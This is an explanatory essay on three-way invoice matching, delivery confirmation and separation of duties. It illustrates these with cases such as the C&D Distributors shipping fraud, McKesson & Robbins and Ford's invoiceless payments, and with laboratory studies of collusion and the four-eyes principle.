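Matching can catch discrepancies only in the fields it compares. Oracle's *3 Way Match Vendor Bill Approval Workflow*, a NetSuite feature, checks payment terms and location as well as quantities and amounts. Other setups compare fewer fields, and comparing unit prices doesn't cover charges that suppliers often add separately, such as shipping.

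In another of Microsoft's examples, Fabrikam orders five machines at $8,000 each, plus $3,000 for shipping and handling. A receiving clerk has recorded all five machines, and the supplier bills $8,100 for each machine and $4,000 for shipping. The unit price and line total are both 1.25% higher than ordered, within Fabrikam's tolerances of 8% and 15%, so the line passes and the company can post the invoice. The item's price and quantity tests don't cover the shipping charge, which rose by a third and accounts for $1,000 of the $1,500 increase. Microsoft's software can track freight as a separate charge, and *Set up Accounts payable invoice matching validation* lists three types of validation besides line matching, but a company that wants this closer control has to set it up.

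The US military lost millions of dollars through shipping charges from C&D Distributors, a small South Carolina company that sold it hardware, plumbing fixtures and electronic parts. The company bid for orders electronically and claimed shipping costs on top of the price of the goods. The military's system processed those claims automatically to get supplies to combat troops quickly.

Heddell (2009), then the Pentagon's acting inspector general, told Congress in *Department of Defense Outsourcing* that C&D had obtained about $20.6 million in fraudulent shipping costs. The last payment before investigators discovered the scheme included $998,798.38 for shipping two 19-cent washers. The New York Sun's *Sisters Defrauded Pentagon of $20 Million* also reported charges of $455,009 for shipping three machine screws to Marines in Iraq and $293,451 for sending an 89-cent washer to a base in Florida.

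The parts cost the military about $68,000 in total, a Pentagon investigator told the newspaper, so it paid roughly $300 in shipping for every dollar of goods. She said the system usually paid shipping bills automatically if they were for combat areas or for American bases labeled "priority". She said the fraud began in 2000, while Heddell said it began in 1997. A lawyer for one of the sisters told CBS News (*Woman Defrauds Defense Dept Out Of $20M*) that investigators had linked between 100 and 125 paid invoices to the fraud, out of more than 10,000 bids over five or six years.

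The military ordered two washers at 19 cents, and the supplier billed for the same quantity and price. If the washers arrived, a three-way match of the item line would have found nothing wrong. The problem was the shipping charge, which needed its own limit. Even a very loose limit, such as holding any shipping bill above $1,000 on goods worth less than $100, would have stopped the charges that the newspapers reported.

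In September 2006, C&D billed $969,000 to ship two more washers, and a purchasing agent rejected the bill. A review then found the payment of $998,798 from earlier that month. The surviving sister, Charlene Corley, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and to launder money. A federal judge sentenced her to six years in prison and ordered her to repay $15.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Woman gets 6 years for Pentagon fraud*. A prosecutor told CBS that the military had changed the payment system.

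Heddell blamed an automated purchasing system that lacked effective internal controls. Automation let the fraud run quickly and on a large scale, but a clerk told to approve priority shipping without checking the amount would have paid the same bills. An automated system could easily have compared the shipping charge with the value of the goods.

### Duplicate invoices

A match that adds up earlier bills catches most simple duplicates. After the company has paid for 90 monitors, B is 90. If the supplier sends the same invoice again, the total billed would be 180 against 90 received, so the invoice fails. Some duplicates still get through:

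- **The second copy has no order number.** If a clerk enters it as an ordinary bill, like one for electricity, the software doesn't connect it to the monitors or their earlier invoice.
- **The order has room left.** A company might set aside $5,000 for copier repairs over the year. If it uses a two-way match, the repairer can bill $800 twice for one visit, because $1,600 is still below the limit.
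- **More goods have arrived in the meantime.** Suppose the supplier delivers 50 monitors, bills for them, and then delivers the other 50. A second copy of the first invoice now passes, because the company has received 100 and paid for only 50.

In the last case, the company hasn't yet lost anything, because it has paid for 100 monitors and has 100 monitors. But when the supplier's real second invoice arrives, the match holds it, since the total invoiced would be 150 monitors. The clerk sees an invoice that looks genuine, a delivery that took place, and a supplier waiting for its money. If she releases the hold without checking the earlier payments, the company pays for 50 monitors twice. Comparing invoice numbers can catch an exact copy of an invoice before it is paid, but not a copy that the supplier has sent under a new number.

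Duplicate billing can also accompany other frauds. A Pentagon spokesman told CBS News that C&D had sometimes billed twice for supplies.

### Orders written after the invoice

The purchase order is useful as evidence because the buyer and the supplier agreed on the price before the invoice arrived. If someone creates the order afterwards, they can copy the figures from the invoice. The two documents will then match, but comparing their prices shows only that someone copied the price correctly.

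An employee may write a purchase order after the invoice arrives without any dishonesty. For example, the employee phones a supplier in an emergency, and the goods and invoice arrive before anyone has written an order. Accounts payable can't match the invoice without one, so the employee writes it then. The purchase may be reasonable, but the manager who should have decided whether to spend the money now has to approve a debt that the company probably already owes.

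Changing an existing order has a similar effect. Workday compares the invoice with the latest version of the purchase order. The buyer may have a good reason for a change, such as a price increase the supplier announced before shipping. But if the buyer raises the monitor price to $204 after seeing the invoice, the price test passes even with a tolerance of zero. The company can detect this by comparing the invoice date with the date of the order or its last change. It can also have someone other than the buyer approve any change made after the invoice date.

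### Exceptions released by habit

Someone with authority can override the hold and pay the full $20,400 without waiting for a corrected bill or the missing monitors. A clerk can also change the receipt record from 90 monitors to 100, perhaps because the supplier insists it shipped all of them. The invoice then passes, and the records show an ordinary match instead of an override.

The software can send an exception to the right person but can't ensure that the person investigates it. NetSuite's workflow routes bills with discrepancies to a supervisor for review. According to OATUG, Oracle's newer Fusion software places a separate hold for each tolerance that a line exceeds, so an invoice whose price and quantity are both too high gets two. Separate holds make it harder to approve one problem while overlooking the other, but they also give a busy supervisor more holds to release, and approving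 them all is the easiest response.

In a forum post titled *PO - tolerance settings*, a user of Oracle's PeopleSoft software described an internal rule of accepting differences of 10% between the receipt and the invoice. The system had no such tolerance, so it flagged these invoices as exceptions, and staff overrode them by hand. The user asked how to make the software accept them automatically.

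One post can't show how common this is, but it does show that a company's practice can be looser than its system settings. Anyone who checked only the settings would have thought that the company reviewed these differences, when it had already decided to accept them. Entering the 10% in the software would make the real rule visible and save the staff some work, although a company that buys expensive goods might first ask whether 10% is too much. Staff who repeatedly override the system also learn to treat exceptions as routine, so they may release one for 30% as readily as one for 3%.

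### What a successful match proves

A successful three-way match shows that the purchase order, receipt and invoice agree on the fields the company chose to compare, within the tolerances it set, but it does not prove that the goods arrived.

Let D be the number of monitors actually delivered. The company wants to pay for no more than that, so it needs B + q ≤ D. With no quantity tolerance, the match checks that B + q ≤ R, where R is the number in the receipt record. This check is enough only if the record does not overstate the delivery (R ≤ D), which the match does not test.

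The corrected invoice for 90 monitors passes if the clerk opened the boxes and counted 90. It also passes if she copied the number from the supplier's packing list, or if no monitors arrived and someone entered 90 to help an accomplice get paid. Stricter tolerances make no difference, because the quantity recorded on the receipt is exactly 90 in each case.

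## How delivery is confirmed

The receipt record matters most in a three-way match because it is the only one of the three documents that should be based on what the company's own staff saw. A buyer can write a purchase order for monitors, and the supplier can write the invoice, without either of them seeing a monitor. If their prices differ, the company can still check the order months later. By then, it is much harder to establish how many monitors were delivered, because staff have spread them around the building and may have lost or stolen a few.

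### At the receiving dock

A company gets its best evidence of delivery when a clerk who had no part in the order counts the goods as they arrive. To protect this count, *Purchase Materials and Supplies*, a checklist from the University of Toledo's internal auditors, recommends restricting access to the receiving area, closing the gates when no delivery is in progress and keeping receiving physically apart from production and shipping. If incoming and outgoing goods share a floor, a clerk may count a crate that was waiting to leave, or a thief may send a newly counted one out with the day's shipments.

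When the monitors arrive, the clerk first checks for a purchase order. Under the checklist, she accepts only goods that have an authorized purchase order or its equivalent, and the company returns or promptly investigates anything else. The software can enforce this by rejecting any receipt without a valid order number. Without this check, a supplier could send goods that nobody ordered, or that the company had canceled, and bill for them.

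She then counts the packages and checks them for damage before she signs the driver's paperwork, since a signature without comment makes a later claim for missing crates hard to prove. The contents need a separate count. If the monitors come in ten crates that should hold ten each, and one crate is empty, anyone who counts only the crates will record 100 monitors. The Toledo auditors suggest counting, weighing or measuring a sample of incoming goods, which saves time but can miss a shortage confined to one crate. If the clerk opens two of the ten crates at random, she has a 20% chance of finding the empty one, whereas weighing all ten would reveal it.

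The clerk may not be able to tell whether a monitor meets the specification. The checklist suggests either training receiving staff to inspect goods or sending the goods to someone who already knows how.

The software compares the quantity she enters with the order and can block a delivery that exceeds the order by more than a set tolerance until someone investigates. Under the checklist, only designated staff may correct receiving reports, which also makes it harder to release a held invoice by raising the count.

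Finally, the clerk hands the monitors to the stockroom or to the office that wanted them. If the recipient counts them again and signs for the number, the two counts will differ if the clerk has kept some.

### Counting without knowing the answer

In a blind count, the clerk does not know how many units the company ordered. The textbook *Accounting Information Systems* describes a "blind purchase order", a copy of the order that goes to the receiving department without the quantity. The clerk can still see that the company ordered monitors from this supplier, so she can accept the delivery, but she has to count the monitors to complete her report.

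A clerk who sees an order quantity of 100 on her screen and a pallet that looks full can enter 100 without counting. The quantity received (R) then equals the quantity ordered (O) whatever arrived, so the software compares the invoice with the order twice. If the screen hides the order quantity, a clerk who skips the count has to guess, and a wrong guess will probably disagree with the order or the invoice.

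The packing list can defeat a blind count, because it usually travels with the goods and a hurried clerk can copy its figures instead of counting. The company therefore has to keep the list from the clerk until she has entered her own count. A dishonest clerk can also ask the buyer for the quantity ordered, so blind counting is a weak defense against two people working together, though it makes honest clerks more accurate.

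It also slows the dock down. The clerk has to count everything, and she can't turn away an excess delivery on the spot because she doesn't know how much was ordered.

### Purchases that bypass the dock

Many purchases never reach a receiving clerk. For these, the Toledo checklist asks for someone to validate and approve the delivery or service before the company processes the payment. The value of that validation depends on who writes the record and what they saw.

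| Form of confirmation | Who writes the receipt record | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Blind count at the dock | Receiving clerk | The goods, which she had to count |
| Dock receipt with the quantity shown | Receiving clerk | The goods, or perhaps only the boxes |
| Confirmation by the requester | Employee who asked for the goods | The goods, often with no colleague present |
| Sign-off on a service | Manager who commissioned the work | The result, but seldom all of the work |
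| Sign-off on software | Administrator | Accounts or license keys that work |
| Delivery to a home | Employee who lives there | The goods, out of any colleague's sight |
| Automatic receipt by date | A program | Nothing |
| Automatic receipt on dispatch | A program that copies the supplier's notice | Nothing |

The office manager who asked for the monitors knows better than a dock clerk whether they are the right ones. But she may confirm too quickly because the supplier is pressing her for payment or because she wants to keep a monitor for herself. Her confirmation is still a partly independent check if a separate buyer chose the supplier and issued the order. If she also placed the order, the company has no independent confirmation of what arrived.

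Delivery of services is harder to confirm than delivery of goods. Suppose a consultant bills 40 hours at $150 an hour, or $6,000, for a report on office layout. The manager has read the report and attended a few meetings, so she can judge whether the report is useful. But she relies on the consultant's timesheet to confirm the 40 hours, and the consultant also prepared the invoice. Delivery would be easier to confirm if the company paid a fixed price for the finished report, because the manager could check everything the company was paying for.

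Software can't be counted on arrival like physical goods. An administrator can look up how many licenses the company holds, but often only in the supplier's own portal. The company can get its own figure by checking how many employees can log in. Similarly, when a laptop is delivered to an employee's home and only the employee and the driver witness it, the company can check whether the laptop later connects to its network.

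Some companies let their software post a receipt automatically when the expected delivery date passes, without anyone confirming that the goods arrived. The software copies the quantity from the purchase order, so checking the invoice against the receipt only repeats the check against the order. The three-way match is then a two-way match between invoice and order, delayed until the expected delivery date.

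Recording the receipt from the supplier's dispatch notice is slightly better. If the supplier's warehouse reports sending 90 monitors and its billing office charges for 100, the quantities don't match and the invoice is held. This catches discrepancies between the supplier's own departments, but it doesn't catch a supplier that overstates both figures or goods lost in transit.

Automatic receipts can make sense for cheap, regular purchases, such as a monthly subscription that employees would complain about if it stopped. But accounts payable may be unable to tell an automatic receipt from one based on a count. A company that uses both should mark the automatic ones so that reviewers know which deliveries nobody has checked.

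### McKesson & Robbins

In the 1930s, the drug company McKesson & Robbins recorded years of purchases that never took place. Its balance sheet for the end of 1937 showed $44.3 million of inventory and $25.8 million owed by customers. About $10 million of that inventory and $9 million of those debts did not exist, according to a letter from the American Institute of Accountants to its members (1939) summarizing testimony at the SEC's hearings.

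The president called himself F. Donald Coster, but his real name was Philip Musica. Two of his brothers also worked at the company under assumed names. One, the assistant treasurer, was in charge of buying crude drugs, and the other ran the production and stock department. A fourth brother helped from outside. On an organization chart, buying and stock-keeping would have looked properly separated.

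The company supposedly bought crude drugs from five suppliers in Canada. From 1935, those suppliers also supposedly stored the drugs until a sales agency, W. W. Smith & Co., sold them abroad. Manning & Company was said to collect the customers' money and pay the suppliers. All seven businesses were dummies run by one or more outsiders working with the brothers. TIME's *Trade Drug Mystery* explained that the department reported a profit each year, which went into the inventory and customer debts on the books.

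The group supported these transactions with false or forged purchase orders, invoices and shipping advices, and the company's ordinary accounting and stock-record staff entered them alongside genuine business. The documents matched because the same few people produced them all. Since the drugs were supposed to be in Canada, nobody at a McKesson dock expected to see them. According to TIME's *ACCOUNTING*, when the fraud came out, a man from the auditing firm Price, Waterhouse & Co. said the fictitious department was "the best-run department in the business".

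Price Waterhouse spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit. The auditors testified that they had compared inventory sheets with the company's stock records, and prices with purchase invoices and trade journals. They had also obtained confirmations of the stock from the Canadian suppliers, mailed directly to the auditors' offices. These would have been good evidence, but the suppliers did not exist. The auditors did not write to the customers to confirm their debts, partly because the president had asked them not to.

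The company's controller testified that the fraud required collusion among the president, the assistant treasurer, the head of the stock department and someone outside the company to send in the papers. TIME reported that the three surviving brothers pleaded guilty after a postal inspector found Musica's handwritten ledgers in a shed near the company's plant in Bridgeport, Connecticut.

During the hearings, the SEC's lawyers asked whether auditors should spot-check inventory, confirm customers' debts directly and find out whether a client's trading partners existed. The SEC's *Accounting Series Release No. 019* (1940) summarized the commission's 501-page report. Auditors then began to observe inventory themselves. More paperwork would not have helped at McKesson, because the brothers and their accomplices could have forged it too. But the drugs were supposedly in Bridgeport until the end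 of 1934, and an auditor could have asked to see them there.

Observing a stock count is a narrower check than confirming deliveries because it shows an auditor only what is in the warehouse that day. It can expose a false receipt only while the company still claims to hold the goods. Once McKesson recorded the imaginary drugs as sold, there was no inventory left to inspect, and the auditors would have needed to find the customers.

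### Ford drops the invoice

In the early 1980s, Ford employed more than 500 people in accounts payable in North America. Managers hoped to reduce that number to 400 with better procedures and new computers. Then they looked at Mazda, whose accounts payable department had five people. Even after adjusting for Mazda's smaller size, Ford concluded that its department was five times as large as it should be. *Reengineering Work* (Hammer, 1990) made the case famous as an example of redesigning work instead of automating it.

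Ford's clerks spent most of their time on invoices that failed the match. The company therefore asked suppliers to stop sending invoices and adopted a new rule, which Hammer summed up as "We pay when we receive the goods." Under the new process, the buyer entered each order in a shared database. The receiving clerk accepted and recorded a delivery if it matched an order in the database, and otherwise sent it back. The computer then compared the order with the receipt and prepared the check.

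Ford's old match had compared 14 items of data across three documents, while the new one compared only the part number, unit of measure and supplier code across two. Without an invoice, Ford could take the price from its own order and the quantity from the clerk's entry, so a supplier could not bill for a higher price.

It also lost the chance to correct the clerk. In each case below, the company has ordered 100 monitors at $200 and received 90. The second column assumes the supplier sends an invoice, and the third assumes the company pays for whatever the clerk records.

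| Clerk's entry and supplier's invoice | Three-way match | Payment on receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk records 90; supplier bills 100 at $204 | Holds the invoice | Pays $18,000 |
| Clerk records 100; supplier bills 90 at $200 | Pays $18,000 | Pays $20,000 |
| Clerk records 80; supplier bills 90 at $200 | Holds the invoice | Pays $16,000 |

Payment on receipt gives the best result when the clerk counts correctly, because the company pays exactly what it owes, without a hold or a $360 overcharge. If she records too many units, an honest supplier's invoice no longer limits the payment. The supplier has less reason to report that error than an undercount, which it will probably complain about.

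Hammer credits the new process with removing discrepancies between the financial and physical records. This simplified the accounts, but the counts could still be wrong. If one entry updates both the stock record and the payment, a miscount affects both.

The redesign also changed people's duties. Receiving clerks had to use computer terminals and decide whether to accept shipments. Buyers had to make sure each order correctly stated where to send the check, which gave them some influence over where the money went. A company that copied Ford would be safer taking payment details from a supplier master file that buyers can't edit. The handbook *Accounting Best Practices* calls paying on the receiving staff's approval alone the most elegant solution to slow matching, but also the one that takes the most work, because the company has to retrain its receiving staff and even its suppliers.

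According to Hammer, Ford cut the number of staff by 75% where it introduced the process. Hammer was a consultant with an interest in the story, which strategy+business, a management magazine, describes as one of the anecdotes on which he and his colleagues built a new consulting practice. His account is decent evidence that matching was expensive and that Ford could do without most of it. But he gives no figures for wrong payments before or after the change, so it is unclear whether Ford paid for more goods that never arrived.

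### Carriers' records and faked deliveries

A company that doubts its own receipt record can look for an independent record of delivery, one that whoever placed the order could not write or alter. The obvious source is the carrier, which issues a bill of lading when it takes the goods, normally listing the packages and their destination. On delivery, the driver records the time and place, often with a signature or a photograph.

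A carrier's delivery record confirms less than a count of the goods does. If a driver delivers ten sealed crates, his record can show that they reached the right address on Tuesday, but not that they held 100 monitors. He hasn't seen inside them, and the description of their contents normally comes from the supplier.

Accounts payable should get the delivery record directly from the carrier, because a supplier or buyer who forwards a copy could change it first. At McKesson, though, even letters sent straight to the auditors were forgeries from senders the fraudsters had invented. Accounts payable therefore also needs to confirm that the carrier exists, without relying on the phone number printed on the document.

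Carriers' workers can have a reason to report false deliveries, since their pay may depend on completing deliveries. In 2025, a former DoorDash driver pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal more than $2.5 million from the company by getting it to pay for deliveries that never happened, according to the Associated Press' *A DoorDash driver says he helped steal more than $2.5 million* (2025).

AI image generators have made delivery photos easier to forge. On December 27, 2025, Byrne Hobart, a writer in Austin, Texas, posted that a DoorDash driver had accepted his order, immediately marked it as delivered and submitted an AI-generated picture of the food at his front door. Dataconomy's *DoorDash bans driver for using AI generated delivery photo* (2026) reproduced the post, which showed the picture beside a photograph of the real door. Small (2026) reported in *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for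 Using AI to Fake Food Delivery* that DoorDash investigated, permanently banned the driver and gave Hobart a refund and a credit.

Small writes that the real door looked nothing like the one in the picture, while The Takeout's *DoorDash AI Delivery Scam Gets One Driver Banned In Texas* found that the picture roughly matched the door's leaded glass, the tiled porch and the doormat. If The Takeout is right, whoever made the picture probably worked from a photograph of the door. Hobart admitted that such a story would be easy to fake. DoorDash banned the driver, which supports Hobart's account, but the public evidence is mainly his own post.

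A similar complaint appeared almost a year later. A customer named Relle said in a TikTok video that he had bought a 50-inch television from Best Buy on November 28, 2026, and that Roadie, a delivery service owned by UPS, had reported it delivered that afternoon. He said the television never came and the delivery photo was AI-generated. According to Ghosh (2026), in *Did Relle get his TV?*, Relle said he could see a crack in a screen in the photo, so he thought someone had made the image on one phone and photographed it with another. His claim remains unconfirmed. The method would work even against an app that accepts only pictures taken on the spot, because the app can't detect whether the camera is pointed at a porch or another phone.

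Hobart and Relle noticed because they were waiting for the goods and knew what their front doors looked like. In a company, the delivery photo may go to an accounts payable clerk in another city who has never seen the loading dock and has no reason to notice that the monitors are missing.

Customers, too, have faked pictures to claim refunds for goods that did arrive. In Los Angeles, a DoorDash customer sent a photo of a badly burnt pizza and received an automatic refund. The restaurant's owner ran the photo through a detection app, which rated it 96% likely to be fake. The kitchen's security footage showed an employee boxing a pizza that wasn't burnt, and DoorDash reversed the refund, according to Popular Science's *Customer busted for using AI image of burnt pizza to scam restaurant*. *Dubai café says customer used AI to fake a food delivery disaster* (Husain, 2026) reports a similar accusation.

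Some of this fraud is organized. Forter, a fraud-prevention firm, identified an operation that had made more than $1 million in refund claims with AI-altered photos of damaged home goods, according to Media Drum World's *Shops face AI-faked photos of ‘broken’ goods in refund claims* (2026). These are all consumer cases, but a company's receiving staff also photograph damaged goods. A dishonest employee could use a fake photo to write off a working monitor and take it home.

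Hannah Marriott, a marketing lecturer at Cardiff Business School quoted by Media Drum World, warned that detection software can be wrong and said the simplest fix was to ask for the item back. A company can do the same with a damaged monitor. To check whether the monitors arrived at all, it can send someone who didn't order them to count them.

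## How much protection separate people give

A second person can protect a company by catching the first person's mistakes or by refusing to help hide wrongdoing. How much protection this adds depends on how often both people fail on the same transaction. Accountants have modeled this since the 1970s, and economists have tested it in laboratory experiments, in which two people sometimes behaved worse than one.

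### When both checks miss the same invoice

Suppose two employees each check every invoice, and each misses 10% of the false ones. If their misses are independent, 1% of the false invoices (10% of 10%) will get past both. But the two employees often miss the same invoices. For example, both may take the quantity from the same packing list or rush on the last day of the month.

Let m be the probability that one person misses a false invoice. If the two people always miss the same ones, the probability that both miss is m. If their misses are independent, it is m². The correlation r measures where a real pair falls between these two cases, so that:

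Probability that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m at 10%, the results are:

| Correlation (r) | Probability that both miss | Missed out of 1,000 false invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

If two employees each miss 10% of false invoices and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between their errors nearly doubles that share, and at a correlation of 1 the second employee catches nothing the first missed. Independence can also matter more than accuracy. Two employees who each miss only 5%, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, together miss about 2.6%.

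A company rarely knows its r, because it may never hear about the invoices that both people missed. It could estimate r by planting false invoices and recording which ones each person catches. The same test would work on two AI models, which may also make the same mistakes.

The second check can also make the first one worse, because a clerk who knows that a colleague will look at the invoice again may take less care over it. If both people do this and each one's miss rate rises from 10% to 20%, together they will miss 4% of false invoices instead of 1%, even if their errors are uncorrelated.

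### Reliability models

The accounting researcher Barry Cushing applied this kind of arithmetic to company controls in *A mathematical approach to the analysis and design of internal control systems* (1973), a working paper that preceded his 1974 article. He borrowed from reliability theory, which engineers use to calculate a system's chance of failure from the failure rates of its parts.

His general formula, which Vasarhelyi (1980), in *A Taxonomization of Internal Controls and Errors for Audit Research*, reproduces, gives the share of transactions that are correct after a check. It allows for a check that raises false alarms and for staff who fail to fix what it finds. With simpler letters and invented figures, the inputs are:

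| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G | Share of invoices that are correct before the check | 90% |
| a | Chance that the check passes a correct invoice | 98% |
| f | Chance that staff recognize a false alarm and change nothing | 50% |
| e | Chance that the check flags a wrong invoice | 90% |
| c | Chance that staff correct a flagged error | 80% |

Share correct afterwards = G × a + G × (1 − a) × f + (1 − G) × e × c

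Out of 1,000 invoices, 900 start out correct. The check wrongly flags 18 of them, and staff introduce errors into nine of those while trying to fix them. Of the 100 wrong invoices, the check flags 90 and staff fix 72. That leaves 963 correct invoices, or 96.3%.

A second check with the same rates raises the figure to 98.0%, and a third to about 98.5%. Further checks cannot raise it above 98.6%, because each one introduces errors into some correct invoices while fixing wrong ones. A company with these rates would gain more from training staff to resolve exceptions properly than from adding a fourth reviewer.

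These results assume that the second check is as good at catching errors the first one missed as it is at catching any others. Cushing's formula also multiplies together the results for different types of error. If 98% of invoices have the right price, 98% have the right quantity, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, about 96% have both right.

Bodnar (1975) extended the model to include human reliability and distinguished checks that follow one another from checks that work in parallel. He also questioned whether researchers could simply multiply the probabilities, but did not resolve the problem. According to Vasarhelyi, Bodnar cited Carmichael's (1970) argument that researchers had to assume independence because accountants commonly held that a control system collapses when people collude.

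Vasarhelyi thought the hardest part of modelling was the lack of independence between controls and between errors. Even his short illustrative lists of business cycles, objectives, departments, controls and errors gave 18,000 possible combinations, and he concluded that a comprehensive formula was infeasible.

The models are most useful for honest mistakes, whose rates a company can measure. They are much less useful for theft, because a thief chooses which transactions to falsify. Two clerks' errors may be only weakly correlated across a thousand ordinary invoices, but the clerks can still agree to approve a false one.

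### What an accomplice costs

When a company separates the buyer from the receiving clerk, a dishonest buyer needs the clerk's help. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), by the economist Jean Tirole, models this kind of arrangement with an owner, a worker and a supervisor. The supervisor sometimes obtains evidence about the worker that the owner can't see. She can hide this evidence but can't invent it. The worker may offer to pay her to hide it, and the owner can prevent the deal by paying her at least as much to reveal it.

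In purchasing, the clerk acts as the supervisor, and the evidence is what she saw on the dock. Suppose the company catches 5% of thefts, and an employee it catches loses $40,000 in wages and penalties. Each person who takes part in a theft then faces an expected loss of $2,000. Someone working alone gains from any theft worth more than $2,000, but two people must steal more than $4,000 for both to gain. They would therefore have no reason to steal ten monitors worth $2,000 in total.

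The buyer also has to reveal at least part of his plan before he knows whether the clerk is willing to take part, which is a risk even if she would have accepted a small bribe.

Separation therefore makes theft less profitable, but a large enough theft can still be worthwhile. If the company offers the clerk $1,000 for reporting an invitation to collude, the pair needs to steal more than $5,000 to make the theft worthwhile. The same reward does little to stop a theft of $50,000. A generous reward could also tempt two employees to stage an attempted theft and split the reward.

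Side agreements are also weak because no court will enforce them. Once the buyer has sold the stolen monitors, he can refuse to give the clerk her share. The two have more reason to keep the bargain if they expect to go on stealing together.

Suppose the buyer and the clerk each make $1,000 a month from the scheme, and the buyer collects all the money first. If he keeps the clerk's share, he gains $1,000 but ends the arrangement. If there is a 90% chance each month that they will still be working together the next month, he can expect another $9,000 from continuing, so he pays her. If the chance is only 40%, he can expect about $667 and does better by cheating her, so a clerk who foresees this has no reason to join.

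This is the argument for rotating staff. In this example, rotation stops the scheme only if it brings the pair's chance of staying together below 50% a month, which requires much more frequent changes than an annual rotation. Abbink (2004) tested this in a laboratory bribery game and found that changing the pairs reduced both the bribes and the harmful decisions that followed.

Rotation has practical limits. A new receiving clerk may not recognize a cheaper model of monitor that her predecessor would have sent back. A company with two people in purchasing can only swap them, and each then inherits records the other may want to hide. Moving clerks also doesn't break up a partnership between a buyer and a supplier. A manager who runs the scheme and decides who moves where can keep her accomplice in place.

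### Two officials and one bribe

Many organizations require two people to approve an important decision, a rule known as the four-eyes principle. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it with 192 participants at the University of Munich.

One player, the briber, could send up to 12 units of experimental money to an official, and the experimenter tripled the amount sent. The official could reject the bribe, accept it and do nothing, or accept it and do the briber a favor. The favor gave the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost outsiders 24. The outsiders were other participants or, in some sessions, the charity Doctors without Borders. The instructions used neutral language and did not mention bribery.

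The same players stayed together for ten rounds and knew which round was the last. Many cooperated, although in theory purely selfish players would not. Selfish officials would not return the favor in the last round, because there was no future bribe to earn. Bribers would expect this and send nothing, which would remove the reason to cooperate in the ninth round, and so on back to the first.

In some groups, two officials had to decide together. Each first chose privately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. After that, an official who opposed the corrupt deal could veto it.

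| Who decided | Share of possible deals that succeeded |
|---|---|
| One official | 25% |
| Two officials, each receiving the full bribe | 47% |
| Two officials, sharing the bribe | 42% |

If each official had been willing a quarter of the time, independently of the other, the two would have agreed on about 6% of deals. Even if their willingness had been perfectly correlated, they would have agreed on only 25%. The higher figures mean that working in a pair made officials more willing to do the favor. The formula for two checks leaves out this change because it treats each person's failure rate as fixed.

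Conferring seems to have caused most of the increase in successful bribes. Among pairs in which each official received the full bribe, the two initially disagreed about returning the favor in 32% of transactions. After learning that they disagreed, they returned it in nearly three-quarters of those cases, although the reluctant official could have stopped it. If their first choices had been final, the success rate would have been about 24%, almost the same as for a single official, though people might have chosen differently had they known those choices were final.

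The messages show why. Of the 132 statements Schikora sorted by content, only about 12% mentioned the harm to others. More than half were about how to keep getting bribes, either by rewarding the briber or by refusing a favor to get a larger bribe next time. Pairs were also more likely than single officials to reward large bribes. Splitting the bribe reduced corruption only slightly, partly because bribers sent more money when two officials had to share it.

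The study was small, with 28 pairs of officials, and nobody risked losing a job. A fixed charge of four units stood in for the risks of corruption. The study also tested joint decisions, which resemble two managers approving a payment more than a clerk counting boxes. The receiving clerk doesn't need the buyer's agreement before she records her count. For joint approvals, though, the result suggests an inexpensive precaution. The company can record each manager's decision before they talk to each other, and ask for a reason if either changes it.

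Later experiments on the four eyes principle had mixed results. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, by Horten, lists two that found more corruption, by Schikora and by Frank and colleagues (2015), and one that found less, by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch added the second person on the briber's side, much like a supplier that requires two of its own managers to approve a payment to a customer's buyer. They found no effect when the players met once, but bribes fell when the players dealt with each other repeatedly.

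Another laboratory study found that the rule reduced corruption by making the outcome of a bribe less certain. The benefit disappeared when players could use an intermediary who knew the smallest bribe the official would accept. A sales agent who has dealt with a purchasing department for years may have similar knowledge.

### Partners who profit together

In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) studied a task closer to the work of a buyer and a receiving clerk, because each partner reported something that nobody else could see. The first player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second player saw that report, then did the same. If the two reports matched, each player earned that number of euros, so a pair of sixes paid €6 each. Otherwise, neither earned anything.

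Honest players would report matching numbers about 17% of the time. The 20 pairs in the main version each played 20 rounds and reported matches 82% of the time. Ten of the 20 second players reported a match in every round. Another 36 people played both roles alone and reported matches 55% of the time.

Pairs lied less when their interests differed. In one version, the second player received €1 per round whatever she reported, while the first still earned money only from matches. Reported matches fell to about 42%. This was below the rate for people working alone, but the comparison is rough because the payments also differed. It suggests that a second person can help prevent false reports if she gains nothing from them. But the rate was still more than twice what honest rolls would produce, so some players lied purely for their partner's benefit.

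Giving the first player the fixed payment instead had nearly the same effect. This surprised the researchers because only the second player's report determined whether the numbers matched. Players also seemed to take cues from each other. In the main version, five first players reported a six in every round, and all five of their partners reported a match every time. Only five of the other 15 partners did.

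Weisel and Shalvi repeated the main comparison with 80 people in the United Kingdom and got similar results. Doubling the payments made no clear difference. The same researchers ran both experiments, so the British one is not an independent replication, but it makes the German result less likely to be a fluke.

The way a company pays its staff can weaken the separation of duties. If a warehouse bonus depends on how quickly invoices clear, the receiving clerk and the buyer both gain when the clerk falsely records all 100 monitors as received. A fixed wage removes her direct gain from a false count, but she may still want to help a colleague, or the buyer may pay her privately.

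### Companies that disclosed weak controls

These experiments didn't involve a working warehouse, so they can't show how much money separation saves a real business. The best-known field evidence comes from US-listed companies, which have to disclose material weaknesses. A material weakness is a flaw in a company's controls serious enough that a significant error could get into the accounts without anyone catching it in time.

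Ge and McVay (2005) studied 261 companies that disclosed at least one material weakness in internal control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Common problems included a lack of segregation of duties, poor reconciliations and weak procedures for closing the books. Companies with weaknesses tended to be smaller, less profitable and more complex, and many had committed too few resources to accounting controls.

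That pattern makes it hard to work out what caused the errors. A small company that is losing money may have one bookkeeper because it can't afford two. It may also make more errors because the bookkeeper is overworked or its accounting software is old. If researchers find more errors at such companies, they can't attribute them all to the lack of a second person.

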